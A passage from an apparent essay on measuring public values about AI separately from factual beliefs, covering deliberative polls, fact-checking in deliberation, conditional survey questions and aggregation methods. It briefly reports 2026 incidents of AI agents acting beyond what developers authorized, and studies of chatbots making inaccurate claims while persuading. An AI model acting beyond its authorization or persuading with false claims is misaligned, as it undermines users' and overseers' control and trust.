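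The organizers should check how many of the 30 had learned the rate. But people who absorb the facts are probably also paying more attention to everything else, including the man's story, so even if all 30 had learned the rate, that would not prove that it changed their minds.

Participants can also learn facts without changing their preferences. American participants in the 2023 forum improved on all five knowledge questions, but their ratings changed measurably, compared with the controls, on only 4 of 36 proposals. This is not necessarily a failure. One question was whether adults should be free to have a romantic relationship with a chatbot, and knowing what a hallucination is has little to do with that. A correct fact may also not be enough to change someone's answer, as with the man in the dose example. But his unchanged answer of "refuse" looks the same as that of someone who read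 the briefing and did not believe it. To distinguish the two, researchers have to ask in the second survey what error rate each person now believes.

### Asking without a weekend of preparation

OpenAI's 2025 exercise and Anthropic's 2023 vote on principles for Claude required much less of each participant than a deliberative poll does. Participants also judged different things in the two projects, which affects how much a factual mistake can matter.

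OpenAI's participants ranked four candidate replies to a prompt. Each reply was one example of what a model might say, so participants could not learn from it how often the model gets such things wrong or what happens to people who follow its advice. Ranking the replies requires some belief about both, and people without better information will guess. OpenAI's reviewers took up several such questions only after the public had finished, so participants could not use the reviewers' answers.

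Anthropic's participants voted on general statements. A person can agree that "The AI should always do the right thing" without knowing anything about AI, so a false belief about the technology can hardly distort that vote. A more specific principle would be more useful to the developer, but false beliefs would be more likely to distort the vote on it. If the statement were "The AI should refuse questions about medicine doses", each person's vote would depend on how often they believed the AI gets such questions wrong, as in an ordinary poll.

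People who answer without a briefing may have different technologies in mind. In a Finnish consultation on the use of AI in public administration, the organizers did not define AI in detail. The *Summary* of the results from Sitra, Finland's public innovation fund, notes that some participants were probably thinking of language models and others of public IT systems in general. Two people could then disagree about a statement because they were thinking of different systems. A one-paragraph definition would fix most of this problem, and the Stanford results suggest that people learn definitions best.

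Short exercises have advantages. OpenAI's reached 19 countries, while the 2023 forum covered four and lost about three-fifths of the people it invited. Briefing a small sample also leaves everyone else uninformed, and they may not accept the sample's conclusions. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* suggests publicizing the participants' reasons along with their conclusions, in the hope that arguments that persuaded a representative sample will carry some weight with the wider public.

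A developer could also combine the two approaches. Suppose it asks 1,000 people whether a chatbot should answer questions about doses, and shows a randomly chosen half of them an extra sentence giving the chatbot's error rate in tests. If the share who say yes differs between the halves by more than about 6 percentage points, the gap would be hard to explain by chance. Since the halves differ only in that sentence, the gap would measure how far this one fact changes the public's answer. Reading the sentence would add a few seconds to the survey.

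## Checking facts while people deliberate

A sentence about the error rate can correct a mistake that the organizers expected, but once participants start talking, they raise things that no briefing covers. Suppose a woman in a discussion about medicine doses has read somewhere that the chatbot cannot tell milligrams from micrograms, which could make a dose a thousand times too large. She believes it and tells her group. The briefing gives the overall error rate but doesn't mention units, so nobody in the group can answer her.

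Discussion can also spread a mistake. Suppose 300 people meet in 30 groups of ten, and six of them (2%), each in a different group, have read and believed the same false story about units. If all six repeat it and half of their 54 listeners accept it, 33 people (11%) will believe it. An ordinary poll of the same 300 people, with no discussion, would find only the original six.

### How a check works

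Checking the woman's claim takes five steps.

1. Notice the claim. A moderator, or software that follows the transcript, picks her remark out of the conversation.
2. Decide whether it is factual. Hers is, because a test could show that it is wrong. "I don't want a machine telling my mother what to take" is a preference, and there is nothing in it to correct.
3. Find evidence. Engineers go through their test results and find 400 questions about micrograms, with 4 harmful errors.
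4. Phrase the correction. For example: "In 400 test questions about micrograms, 4 answers contained a harmful error, about the same rate as for other questions."
5. Return it to the group before anyone gives a final rating. The other five groups that heard the story need it too.

Automated systems work in much the same order. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (2025), a survey of the field, lists the steps as detecting a claim, retrieving evidence, predicting a verdict and generating a justification for it. It calls the verdict arguably the most crucial step. When the aim is to learn what people value, though, retrieving evidence and generating a justification can do as much damage as predicting the verdict.

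Suppose a man says, "This chatbot is too dangerous," and a checker replies, "False. Only 1% of its answers contain a harmful error." The figure is right, but if he thinks one harmful error cancels out 200 useful answers, then 1% is too dangerous for him. The checker has told him, in front of the group, that his value judgment is a factual mistake. The word "only" also implies that 1% is a small number. A better reply would give the rate and its source and let him decide whether it changes his mind.

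### The Citizens' Initiative Review

In Oregon and some other US states, voters decide directly on proposed laws. Oregon set up the Citizens' Initiative Review in 2009 to help voters judge campaigners' claims about what those laws would do. *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge* (Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. A state commission chooses a measure, and an outside organization recruits a panel of 20 to 24 registered voters by stratified random sampling. For four or five days, the panelists question campaigners from both sides and independent experts, and discuss the answers in small groups. They then write a one-page statement with their key factual findings and what they consider the strongest accurate arguments for and against the measure. The state prints the statement in the pamphlet it mails to every registered voter.

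The panelists do most of the checking themselves. They decide which claims matter, ask for evidence and write the result in words other voters can follow. That result also reaches far more people than are on the panel.

Gastil and colleagues pooled survey experiments on 13 reviews held in five states between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 registered voters. They randomly varied what voters read, then asked them to mark claims about the measure as true or false and to say how sure they were. There were 82 claims in all. An answer scored from −2 (confident and wrong) to +2 (confident and right), with 0 for "don't know". The share of correct answers varied as follows:

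| Voters compared | Without the panel's statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All voters in the experiments | 44% | about 60% |
| Official voter guide alone, or the statement alone | 44% | 50% |
| Official guide alone, or the guide plus the statement | 49% | about 60% |

The article also gives the gain in the first row as about 10 percentage points, which would put readers at 54%, not 60%. Either way, many readers still got the answers wrong. The average effect was small, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the first review, on prison sentences, produced no gain.

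Of the 69 claims with enough respondents to analyze separately, 33 showed a significant gain in accuracy among people who read the statement, and 3 showed a significant loss. But with 69 tests, one would expect three or four significant results by chance, some of them losses. After Gastil and colleagues corrected for this, 21 gains and no losses remained.

Democrats and Republicans gained about equally, which is encouraging because people often reject facts that don't suit their party. A reanalysis by Ársælsson and Gastil (2025), *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?*, found somewhat smaller gains among Asian, Black and Hispanic voters than among white voters. Reading the statement raised the share of confident, correct answers by about 10 points among white voters and 7 among Hispanic voters. Differences in prior knowledge or in faith in deliberation did not explain the gap. Ársælsson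 and Gastil suggest that minority voters may doubt that such a small panel represents them. If corrections work less well for one group, people could mistake its remaining factual errors for a difference in values.

The true-or-false claims came from the panels' own statements, so the scores show how well voters learned a panel's findings. They are weaker evidence that those findings were correct. The ballot measures also tended to raise technical questions more than moral ones, which probably made it easier to agree on what counted as a fact.

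A developer could ask a similar panel to test the claims that the developer and its critics make about a chatbot, then send the panel's page to everyone who takes the developer's survey. That would work for a few important disputes, but it would be far too slow for the woman's remark about micrograms, which needs an answer the same afternoon.

### A chatbot limited to the briefing

Before Meta's 2025 forum on AI glasses, participants could question a chatbot that contained only the forum's briefing materials and declined to answer anything else. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports that 56.5% of the US participants used it. Blank (2026) writes in *Testing an AI Chatbot in a Citizens’ Assembly* that people who run citizens' assemblies seem increasingly interested in such tools.

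The restriction makes it easier for an advisory committee to vet what participants learn, and it probably makes invented answers less likely. But it also prevents the chatbot from addressing claims the organizers didn't foresee. If the woman had asked it about micrograms, it could not have answered. And because participants used it before the event, it could not respond to anything they said to each other once they met.

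The lab published how many people used the chatbot but not whether they learned more than the others. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, since the people who chose to use it may already have been more interested in the subject. Offering it to a random half of the participants would be a fairer test.

### Automated fact-checkers

Software that searches the web can check claims that no briefing covers. *ClaimCheck* (Putta, Devasier and Li, 2025) describes a system that plans its searches, retrieves and summarizes evidence, searches again if needed, and then gives a verdict. On AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims, the system was right 76.4% of the time, better than earlier systems that used much larger models. Newer models may do better.

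Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for a checker used during a live deliberation, where the task is probably harder. AVeriTeC supplies claims that somebody has already picked out and written down. In conversation, a person might say "it does that thing with the units", and software has to work out what the claim is before it can check it.

An accuracy of about 76% could also mean that most of a checker's corrections are wrong. Suppose (with invented numbers) that participants make 100 factual claims, of which 80 are true and 20 are false, and that the checker judges 76% of each kind correctly. It will catch about 15 of the false claims, but it will also mark about 19 of the true ones as false. More than half of its 34 corrections would be wrong, and a participant who had the facts right might give them up. The organizers could have a person review those 34 before the group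 sees them. This is less work than checking all 100 claims by hand, though it wouldn't catch the five false claims the software missed.

A checker's sources also affect its verdicts. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026), people checked news headlines with a left-leaning or a right-leaning chatbot, each with its own set of web sources. Both chatbots labeled most headlines correctly, but their accuracy depended partly on those sources. Participants who could choose a chatbot tended to pick the one that matched their politics. A deliberating group needs a checker that people on both sides will believe. If each participant chooses their own, the group could end up with two versions of the facts.

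### The Habermas Machine

Some AI systems for deliberation do not check facts. One is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in 2024 and which helps small groups find common ground. Up to five participants each write an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines these predicted rankings as if they were votes and shows the winning statements to the group. Participants rank them and criticize the winner, and the system writes revised versions, which they rank again. In experiments, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups were less divided afterwards.

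Several of the system's developers acknowledge in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) that the original design "deliberately bracketed" whether participants were well informed. It put treating opinions fairly ahead of evaluating their content. This is a reasonable choice for a mediator, which would lose people's trust if it seemed to take sides. But suppose four out of five participants mistakenly write that the chatbot gets a third of all doses wrong. A statement that repeats this may well win because most of them will endorse it, and the mistake would then have the whole group's backing.

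The round of criticism gives a better-informed participant a chance to object. Tessler and colleagues report that the revised statements tended to give minority views more than proportional weight. That would help a participant who knows the true error rate, but it would equally help an objector who was the only misinformed person in the group.

Tessler and colleagues discuss several ways to bring facts into a deliberation. An AI assistant could talk to each participant before the group meets, using either vetted materials or the web, and help them test their assumptions. Or participants could attach notes to each other's factual claims, as in Community Notes on the social network X. AI would help them find sources, and a process like the Habermas Machine's would select the notes with broad support. Tessler and colleagues warn that an assistant could interrupt the discussion, steer people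 toward a conclusion or unfairly silence a minority. One-on-one coaching also builds rapport, which makes manipulation easier.

An advantage of notes from participants is that no single checker decides what is true. But requiring broad support is an unreliable way to filter notes when most people share the same mistake. If nine people in a group of ten have read the false story about micrograms, a note correcting it may never get enough support to appear.

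### Six AI models and four deliberative polls

If an AI assistant is going to talk to participants before they meet, it matters how such conversations change opinions. The experiment with six AI models from the previous section, reported in *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), offers some evidence. It had 4,088 participants and covered 65 proposals on 12 topics, half of them from Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of participants were assigned to discuss their topic, and the rest were a control group that discussed travel.

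The models received no briefing materials. Their only standing instruction in the topic discussions, according to Hewitt and colleagues, was not to reveal their name or company. Participants rated the proposals from 0 to 10, talked to a model for about ten minutes on average, and then rated the proposals again.

Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on US political questions and 1.30 points on questions about chatbots. These averages count movement in either direction, so they are not comparable with the net shifts that deliberative polls report, in which rises and falls cancel out. Some of the movement would occur even if people answered the same question twice without deliberating.

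To compare the two kinds of discussion, Hewitt and colleagues calculated the net shift on each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the deliberative polls tended to gain support after the AI conversations too. This association was statistically significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 for politics and 0.01 for chatbots), and there was no sign of it among people who had discussed travel. A low p-value means an association is unlikely to be a fluke, but it doesn't measure how strong the association is.

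In the polls on US politics, opinions became less spread out and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. But after the AI conversations, opinions were slightly more spread out, though not significantly more than in the control group, and the party gap did not shrink. This may be because the models told people what they wanted to hear, but the experiment did not test that.

Even a perfect correlation would not show that the models had left people better informed. In a deliberative poll, for example, average support for answering dose questions might rise from 4 to 5 because people learn that the error rate is 1%, not 5%. In a separate experiment, a chatbot might also raise support from 4 to 5 by telling people that it never makes harmful errors. The two shifts would match, even though the second group had replaced one false belief with another.

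The researchers also say in their essay for the Cosmos Institute that a model might move people in the "right" direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They recommend also testing whether models lead people to believe true information. In this experiment, they asked participants how accurate the chatbot seemed but did not report testing what participants knew. Such ratings are a poor substitute for a test, because participants rated GPT-5 well below the other models on most qualities, yet it changed their opinions about as much.

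*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how accurate chatbots were when they argued about politics in a larger set of conversations. An AI model with web search scored their claims from 0 to 100. The average was 77, and 81% of claims scored above 50, which the researchers counted as accurate. The best predictor of how persuasive a model was was the number of checkable claims it made, but the models that made the most claims also tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told models to persuade people with information, only 62% of the claims made by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, and 56% of those made by GPT-4.5.

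These models are now old, and organizers of a deliberation would not normally tell an assistant to persuade anyone, so the assistant's error rate might be much lower. But participants can't judge its accuracy by how many facts it gives, since a long list of facts can persuade people even when many of the facts are wrong.

### Trusting the checker too much or too little

A correction works only if people believe it, but people can also believe a wrong correction. In the Citizens' Initiative Review experiments, voters with more faith in ordinary people's ability to deliberate learned more from the panel's statement. That faith is useful when the panel is right. But if a checker wrongly tells a nurse that her figure for a safe dose is out of date, a group that trusts the checker more is more likely to ignore the nurse, even though she was right.

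DemNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, worries that AI could do too much of the participants' thinking. It warns against tools that present ready-made conclusions, decide what participants don't know, or weigh competing views for them. An automated fact-checker can easily do the first two.

Other people may distrust the checker from the beginning. In February 2025, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch showed 1,850 people in Germany descriptions of deliberation tasks, such as fact-checking or summarizing, and randomly varied whether a human or an AI would do each one (*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, 2025). People were less willing to take part when AI did the work, and they expected the discussion to be worse. This result combines 12 tasks, so it doesn't show how much people mind AI fact-checking in particular. Even so, 20% of the US participants in the forum on AI glasses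 agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. The platform's job was to run the discussion, and software that openly corrected people might arouse more suspicion.

This distrust is a particular problem when the subject is AI. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch found that AI involvement put people off more if they saw AI as risky. A developer that uses an AI checker to remove factual mistakes might therefore lose many of the participants most worried about its product. Their absence, rather than better information, would then make the result look more favorable to AI.

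DemNext is more comfortable with AI that sorts participants' questions and passes them to experts. In the example about units, software could detect the woman's claim, group it with the same claim from the other five discussions, and put it to a pharmacist and an engineer in the next full session. The experts might also be wrong, but she could ask them how they know.

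## Asking what people would want if a stated fact were true

Briefings and fact-checks work only if participants believe them. A conditional preference question asks people to suppose that a fact is true, whatever they believe, and to say what they would then want. For example, a survey could ask, "Suppose 1 in 100 of the chatbot's answers about medicine doses contained a harmful error. Should it answer such questions or refuse?" A respondent who thinks the real rate is 5 in 100 can answer without changing her mind. The 2024 survey on workplace rules used the same idea and found that demand for strict rules depended on what AI would do to jobs.

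### Finding the point where an answer changes

A developer can learn little about someone's values from a single conditional answer, but a lot from answers at several error rates. In the dose example, a person should say "refuse" if their k, the number of useful answers that one harmful error cancels out, is above (1 − p)/p, where p is the error rate. This threshold is 99 at an error rate of 1% and 49 at 2%. So someone who says "allow" at 1% and "refuse" at 2% thinks one harmful error cancels out between 49 and 99 useful answers.

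A third question, at 1.5%, narrows the range. The threshold is then about 66, so "allow" would put k between 49 and 66, and "refuse" would put it between 66 and 99. The first respondent in the dose example, whose k is 50, would say "allow" at 1.5%. The man whose k is 200 would refuse at all three rates but allow answers at 0.4%, where the threshold is 249. Unlike an ordinary poll, these questions distinguish these two people, and neither needs to know the real error rate.

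The developer should ask the whole question again at each rate instead of asking whether a higher rate would change the person's mind. Graham and Coppock (2021) found that people asked how a piece of information changed their attitude often report their current attitude instead of how much it changed. Asking what their attitude would have been without the information greatly reduced this bias.

It also helps to ask about a chatbot that never makes harmful errors (p = 0). Answering is then better than refusing for any k, so someone who still says "refuse" must have a reason that no value of k can represent. She may hold as a protected value that machines should not give medical advice, or she may not believe that an error-free chatbot is possible.

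The calculation assumes that people care only about the average result, but they differ in how they feel about risk. In *Eliciting and Assessing our Moral Risk Preferences*, Yeo found that some people preferred and others avoided the gamble of trying to rescue more people with a lower chance of success, rather than fewer with a higher chance. A cautious person with a k of 50 might start refusing at 1% instead of about 2%, and the developer would overestimate her k. Describing the errors as a total might reduce this problem, because "10,000 harmful errors in 1 million answers" sounds less like a gamble than "a 1% chance of a harmful error", but a developer would have to test that.

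Some evidence suggests that people respond to such numbers. *Ratio and Probability in Moral Judgment* (Ryazanov, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports six studies that varied how many lives were at stake and how certain the outcomes were. It concludes that people are sensitive to expected value, even though they do not judge by consequences alone. An estimated k is therefore informative, but only a rough measure of how someone weighs errors against useful answers.

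Respondents may also react more to how the rates compare with each other than to their size. Someone who sees 1% and 2% together may think it sensible to accept the lower rate and reject the higher one, especially if she doesn't know whether 2% is a lot. To check for this, the developer could ask half of the respondents about 1% and 2%, and the other half about 2% and 4%. If "allow" is much more common at 2% when 2% is the lower rate, people's answers depend partly on which other rate they were shown.

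### Using the answers again when the facts change

The main advantage of conditional questions is that a developer can reuse the answers. Suppose 1,000 people answer the dose question at four error rates. (The percentages in the last column are invented.)

| Error rate in the question | Largest k that supports "allow" | Share who say "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 199 | 70% |
| 1% | 99 | 55% |
| 2% | 49 | 40% |
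| 5% | 19 | 15% |

If tests put the real rate at 1%, a 55% majority wants the chatbot to answer. If an update later raises the rate to 2%, the developer can see from the table, without running another survey, that support would fall to 40%. The developer could not have worked this out from an ordinary poll's single percentage.

The table also helps the developer decide what to measure. If its engineers disagree about whether the rate is 1% or 2%, more testing is worthwhile because the majority view differs between those rates. Most people would want the chatbot to refuse at either 2% or 5%, so testing to tell those two rates apart is less useful.

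This kind of question could have clarified public judgments about AI agents. In the industry forum of November 2025, participants were more open to agents handling medical and financial tasks if the agent had to get the user's approval first. This was before the incidents of 2026, in which agents went beyond what their developers had authorized. Participants who had assumed that an agent would always wait for approval might now answer differently, while those who had allowed for occasional failures might not. A developer cannot tell from the 2025 results how many participants were in each group.

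The organizers could have asked a conditional version: "Suppose an agent acted without approval in 1 of every 100,000 tasks. Would you let it pay your bills?" They could then have repeated the question for 1 in 1,000. After the incidents, a developer could have looked up the answers for whatever rate the new evidence supported.

The forum on AI glasses, held in the same month, has a similar gap. After deliberation, only 19.6% of participants supported letting the AI assistant decide how people may use the glasses in public, and 65.5% opposed it, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab. Bad news about agents would probably not reverse that majority. But the figures don't show whether opponents would accept an assistant with a long record of good decisions or object to any machine deciding.

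Answers can be reused only for facts that the organizers thought to vary, and an incident may reveal a kind of failure that nobody had considered, such as two agents helping each other get around a rule. People's values can also change. Someone whose father was poisoned by a wrong dose may weigh errors more heavily afterwards, and then the developer has to ask again.

Varying more facts also quickly produces too many questions. Four facts with three levels each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations. Researchers often handle this with conjoint analysis, in which each respondent judges a few randomly chosen combinations and a statistical model estimates from everyone's answers how much each fact matters. This saves time, but the results depend partly on the model's assumptions about how the facts combine.

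### AI glasses today and in ten years

The forum on AI glasses did include some conditional questions. Participants rated several proposals for the present, then rated the same proposals for a future, ten years away, in which people commonly wear AI glasses. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab reports the following support after deliberation:

| Proposal | Today | In ten years |
|---|---|---|
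| The user controls when the glasses process and record | 85.5% | 82.6% |
| The glasses choose what to record but ask first | 46.0% | 40.5% |
| The glasses always process and record on their own | 16.0% | 16.2% |
| People decide for themselves how to use them in public | 67.9% | 66.3% |
| Governments decide how people use them in public | 38.9% | 37.0% |
| Companies decide how people use them in public | 23.9% | 20.4% |
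| The AI assistant decides how people use them in public | 19.6% | 19.7% |
| There are no rules for using them in public | 24.3% | 26.2% |

The lab found no significant difference between the present and the future for the first three proposals. It concluded that participants value control over what their glasses capture whether or not the glasses are common. That reading is reasonable, and if it is right, a company would not need to revisit the rule just because sales had grown.

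But the future question changed both the number of people wearing glasses and the date, which was now ten years later. Many participants assumed that by then the technology would be better at operating on its own, though the organizers had not told them so. One expected the glasses to have settings, as phones and computers do. Others raised new worries, such as losing the ability to think critically.

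These assumptions may have hidden an effect. Expecting better technology might have made some participants more willing to accept glasses that record on their own, while expecting to be surrounded by them made others less willing. The two changes could have cancelled out, leaving support at about 16% in both cases. To find out, the organizers could have written four versions of the question, combining "few people wear them" or "most people wear them" with "they record a stranger by mistake once a day" or "once a year".

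Some of the differences between answers about the present and the future shrank after deliberation. Support for letting companies decide was initially 22.7% for today and 15.0% for the future, and this gap fell from 7.7 to 3.5 points. Support for letting the AI assistant decide was initially 21.5% for today and 14.6% for the future, and this gap almost disappeared. Participants may have concluded that the same arguments applied in both cases, or they may have stopped paying attention to the hypothetical. The organizers could have found out which by asking participants what they had imagined.

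### Rating likelihood and value separately

Researchers can also ask one question about how likely an outcome is and another about how good or bad it would be. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues did this in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2025), which surveyed 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them also in Germany. Each person rated 15 statements about what AI might do, drawn at random from a list of 71. One question asked whether the development would happen within ten years. Another began "Assuming this development comes true" and asked whether it would be positive or negative.

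The table gives average ratings for five of the statements, on a scale from −100 (will not happen, or negative) to +100 (will happen, or positive).

| In ten years, AI ... | Likelihood, experts | Likelihood, public | Value, experts | Value, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 | −51 | −46 |
| makes independent decisions that affect our lives | +57 | +34 | −6 | −29 |
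| decides on medical treatments | +47 | +30 | +39 | −15 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 | −92 | −66 |
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | −81 | −43 |

The experts and the public disagreed about whether humans would lose control of AI, but they gave similar ratings of how bad that would be. Both groups thought it fairly likely that AI would decide on medical treatments, but the experts liked the idea and the public did not. A poll that asked only whether people were worried about each development would mix disagreement about what will happen with disagreement about what is desirable.

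Across all 71 statements, the two groups' average ratings agreed more closely on value (a correlation of 0.855) than on likelihood (0.734). Among the public, people who thought the developments more likely did not rate them noticeably better or worse (a correlation of 0.04), so respondents seem to have treated the two questions as separate.

The value ratings still depend on facts that the statements leave open. An expert may imagine an AI that chooses treatments more accurately than doctors, while a member of the public imagines one that makes dangerous mistakes. They would then give different ratings even if they had the same values. A statement such as "AI decides on medical treatments and makes half as many mistakes as doctors" would give both the same accuracy to assume, but it would leave other facts open, such as who is responsible when something goes wrong.

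In the last two rows of the table, both groups oddly rated the destruction of humanity as less bad than misuse by criminals. About 230 members of the public rated each statement, so a gap of 23 points is probably not due to chance differences in who rated which. People may have found the end of humanity too far-fetched to imagine, and rated it less bad because they doubted it would happen. Speed could also have contributed, since the median member of the public finished the whole survey in under ten minutes. Brauner and colleagues acknowledge that they captured emotional reactions more than careful judgments.

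### When people do not accept the stated fact

If people's doubts affect their answers in this way, a conditional question doesn't separate their values from their beliefs about the facts. Experiments on moral dilemmas suggest that this happens often. *Certain Outcomes, Uncertain Intuitions* (Ryazanov, Knutzen and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies in which 968 participants were told explicitly that an action would have a particular outcome. Participants still used their own estimates of how likely the outcome was, and those estimates influenced their moral judgments.

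In two well-known dilemmas, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the first, you can pull a switch to send it down a track where it will kill one person. In the second, you can stop it only by pushing someone off a footbridge into its path. Experimenters state that either action will save the five, but a person may reasonably doubt that a human body would stop a trolley. Shou and Song (2017), in *Decisions in moral dilemmas*, used two dilemmas like these and found that people perceived different probabilities in each, and that these perceptions were associated with their choices. Part of what looks like a moral objection to pushing may therefore be doubt that it would work, although people who dislike pushing may also talk themselves into doubting it.

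In the dose example, this could badly distort the estimate of someone's values. Suppose the first respondent always assumes the real error rate is twice the stated one. When the survey states 0.5%, she imagines 1% and says "allow". When it states 1%, she imagines 2% and says "refuse". A developer that uses the stated rates will conclude that her k is between 99 and 199, although it is really 50.

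The remedy is to ask her afterwards what rates she had in mind. If she says 1% and 2%, the developer can use those figures to correctly place her k between 49 and 99.

*Scenario Adjustment in Stated Preference Research* (Cameron, DeShazo and Johnson, 2009) analyzes a large health survey that used a version of this method. US adults chose one of two hypothetical programs to reduce their risk of particular illnesses, or neither. Each program had a monthly price, and the survey stated when the respondent would fall ill without a program. For example, a program might reduce the risk of having a heart attack at 67 from 40 in 1,000 to 36 in 1,000, for $17 a month. After each choice, respondents said when they thought the programs would begin to benefit them.

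Respondents' answers matched the stated timing for only 4,133 of 13,884 programs, or about 30%. For 59% they expected to benefit sooner than the survey implied, and for 11% later. For another 1,156 programs, they thought they would never benefit. Cameron and colleagues call this "scenario adjustment", meaning that people answer the question but replace part of it without saying so. This is harder to notice than rejection, because the respondent still gives an ordinary-looking answer.

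Cameron and colleagues then estimated how people's choices varied with the gap between the stated timing and their own expectation, and calculated what they would probably have chosen without the gap. For a 45-year-old with an income of $42,000, this correction raised the estimated value of reducing the risk of sudden death by one in a million from $4.57 to $6.10 if the danger was immediate. If the danger was 20 years away, the correction lowered the estimate from $2.43 to below zero, which the researchers treated as zero. Many respondents had apparently imagined an earlier benefit than the survey described, so the uncorrected figures made people seem more willing to pay for distant benefits than they were.

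The 30% figure may understate how many people accepted the scenario, because the question asked when respondents would begin to "value highly" the benefits. Someone who accepted that she would fall ill at 77 might want protection at 70. Cameron and colleagues conceded that the wording may not have been ideal. The correction also relies on the same people's reports of both their expectations and their choices, and a trait such as general anxiety about health could affect both.

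Researchers don't always want this correction. People may also adjust stated facts to fit their own expectations when they buy real products, so a company may predict sales better by leaving those expectations in. But a developer that wants to know what people value, regardless of what they believe about its chatbot, needs the correction.

It also helps to state facts that people can believe. The health survey never described an illness as starting immediately, because respondents would have found that implausible (so the $4.57 and $6.10 above are extrapolations). A developer whose chatbot makes harmful errors in about 1% of answers will probably get better responses to questions that suppose error rates of 0.5% and 2% than to one that supposes a rate of 1 in a billion.

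### When one stated fact changes other beliefs

A respondent who accepts the stated error rate may still infer other things from it. If she reads that a chatbot makes harmful errors in 2% of its answers, she may decide that its developer is careless and probably leaks health records too. If she then switches from "allow" to "refuse", she does so partly because of privacy, but the developer will attribute the whole change to concern about errors.

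Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, measured how common such side effects are. They told 3,080 Americans about an unnamed country that was six months from having a nuclear bomb, and asked whether they would support attacking it. They randomly described the country as either a democracy or a non-democracy. They also asked about ten other characteristics of the country, such as its wealth, its main religion and whether it was a US ally.

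In the basic version, the word "democracy" changed people's beliefs about all ten traits. Respondents thought a democracy was more likely to be rich, mostly Christian and allied with the United States. These guesses are sensible, because such traits often go together, but they make it hard to tell whether people were reluctant to attack a democracy because it was a democracy or because they had pictured a friendly country.

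Dafoe and colleagues compared three remedies.

- **Asking people to think in the abstract.** Telling respondents that the situation was general and not about a specific country had almost no effect on the imbalance.
- **Stating the other facts too.** Giving details about trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences in those beliefs and closely related ones, but seldom removed them completely. Beliefs about characteristics that the description left out, such as religion and oil reserves, still differed a lot.
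- **Making the fact depend on chance.** In this version, the country had been a fragile democracy until an officer shot at its president. Either the president died and the army took over, or he survived and so did the democracy. Because a near miss has little to do with a country's religion or wealth, most of the differences became much smaller.

Stating more facts can also backfire. If the researchers had placed the country in the Middle East, for example, the word "democracy" would have become a stronger clue to its religion. A long list of details can also make the country hard to believe in.

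Using chance has drawbacks too. The result applies only to the kind of country in the story, and respondents may feel sympathy for a president who has just survived a shooting. Dafoe and colleagues checked for this with a version in which the target was a dictator whose death led to democracy, and got a similar result. In a separate experiment about subsidized childcare, a lottery for places reduced the side effects without eliminating them. One possible reason is that people who lost the lottery assumed there had been very few places.

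In every version of the nuclear experiment, people were less willing to attack a democracy, so these side effects don't always overturn a result. But a developer that wants to estimate k needs to know the exact error rate at which people change their minds, and even a small side effect can move that rate.

A dose question that uses chance might describe a company that trains two copies of a chatbot in the same way. By luck, one copy makes harmful errors in 1% of its answers about doses and the other in 2%, and a lottery decides which copy each region gets. Half of the respondents read that their region got the first copy, and the other half read that it got the second. Since the same company made both copies, respondents should learn little from the error rate about how careful the company is.

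The developer should then ask both halves how likely they think the company is to leak health records. If those who read "2%" think a leak is more likely, the error rate is still affecting their beliefs about privacy. The developer can then add a sentence about privacy to both versions and test the question again.

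## Combining expert facts with public values in one decision

Conditional questions can show how heavily someone weighs a harmful error, and tests can show how often errors happen. The developer still has to turn the two into one decision. The usual way is to calculate the expected value of each option, by multiplying the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results:

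expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

Experts supply the probabilities (p) and the public supplies the values (v). The medicine-dose example used this formula with two outcomes, and the Denver study's weighted ratings used a closely related one.

However, people's values differ. Suppose tests put the chatbot's harmful error rate at 1%, and three people think that one harmful error cancels out 30, 40 and 1,000 useful answers respectively. If a useful answer counts as +1, answering a question is worth an average of +0.69 to the first person, +0.59 to the second and −9.01 to the third. The average across the three is −2.58, so a developer that averages their values will make the chatbot refuse. But if the developer uses each person's values to work out whether they should favor answering or refusing, and counts the results as votes, answering wins by two to one.

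Averaging accounts for how strongly people feel, but it lets one person with an extreme number outweigh the others and gives people a reason to exaggerate. It also assumes that a useful answer is worth the same to all three people, though none of them said so. Counting votes avoids these problems but ignores how much the third person would mind. Choosing between the two methods is itself a value judgment, so the engineers' tests can't settle it.

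### When the formula overrules everyone

Both methods can reject an option that everybody wants. Suppose a developer is considering whether to launch a memory feature that could make users emotionally attached to its chatbot, and two people, A and B, have an equal say. Not launching is worth 0 to both.

A thinks the probability of attachment is 0.9, and she welcomes it because lonely users would have company. She gives attachment a value of +1. If nobody becomes attached, she thinks the company will have stored private conversations for nothing, which she values at −3. B sees the feature as a handy tool, worth +1 as long as nobody becomes attached. He values attachment at −3 but gives it a probability of only 0.1. Their expected values are:

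A: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6

B: 0.1 × (−3) + 0.9 × 1 = +0.6

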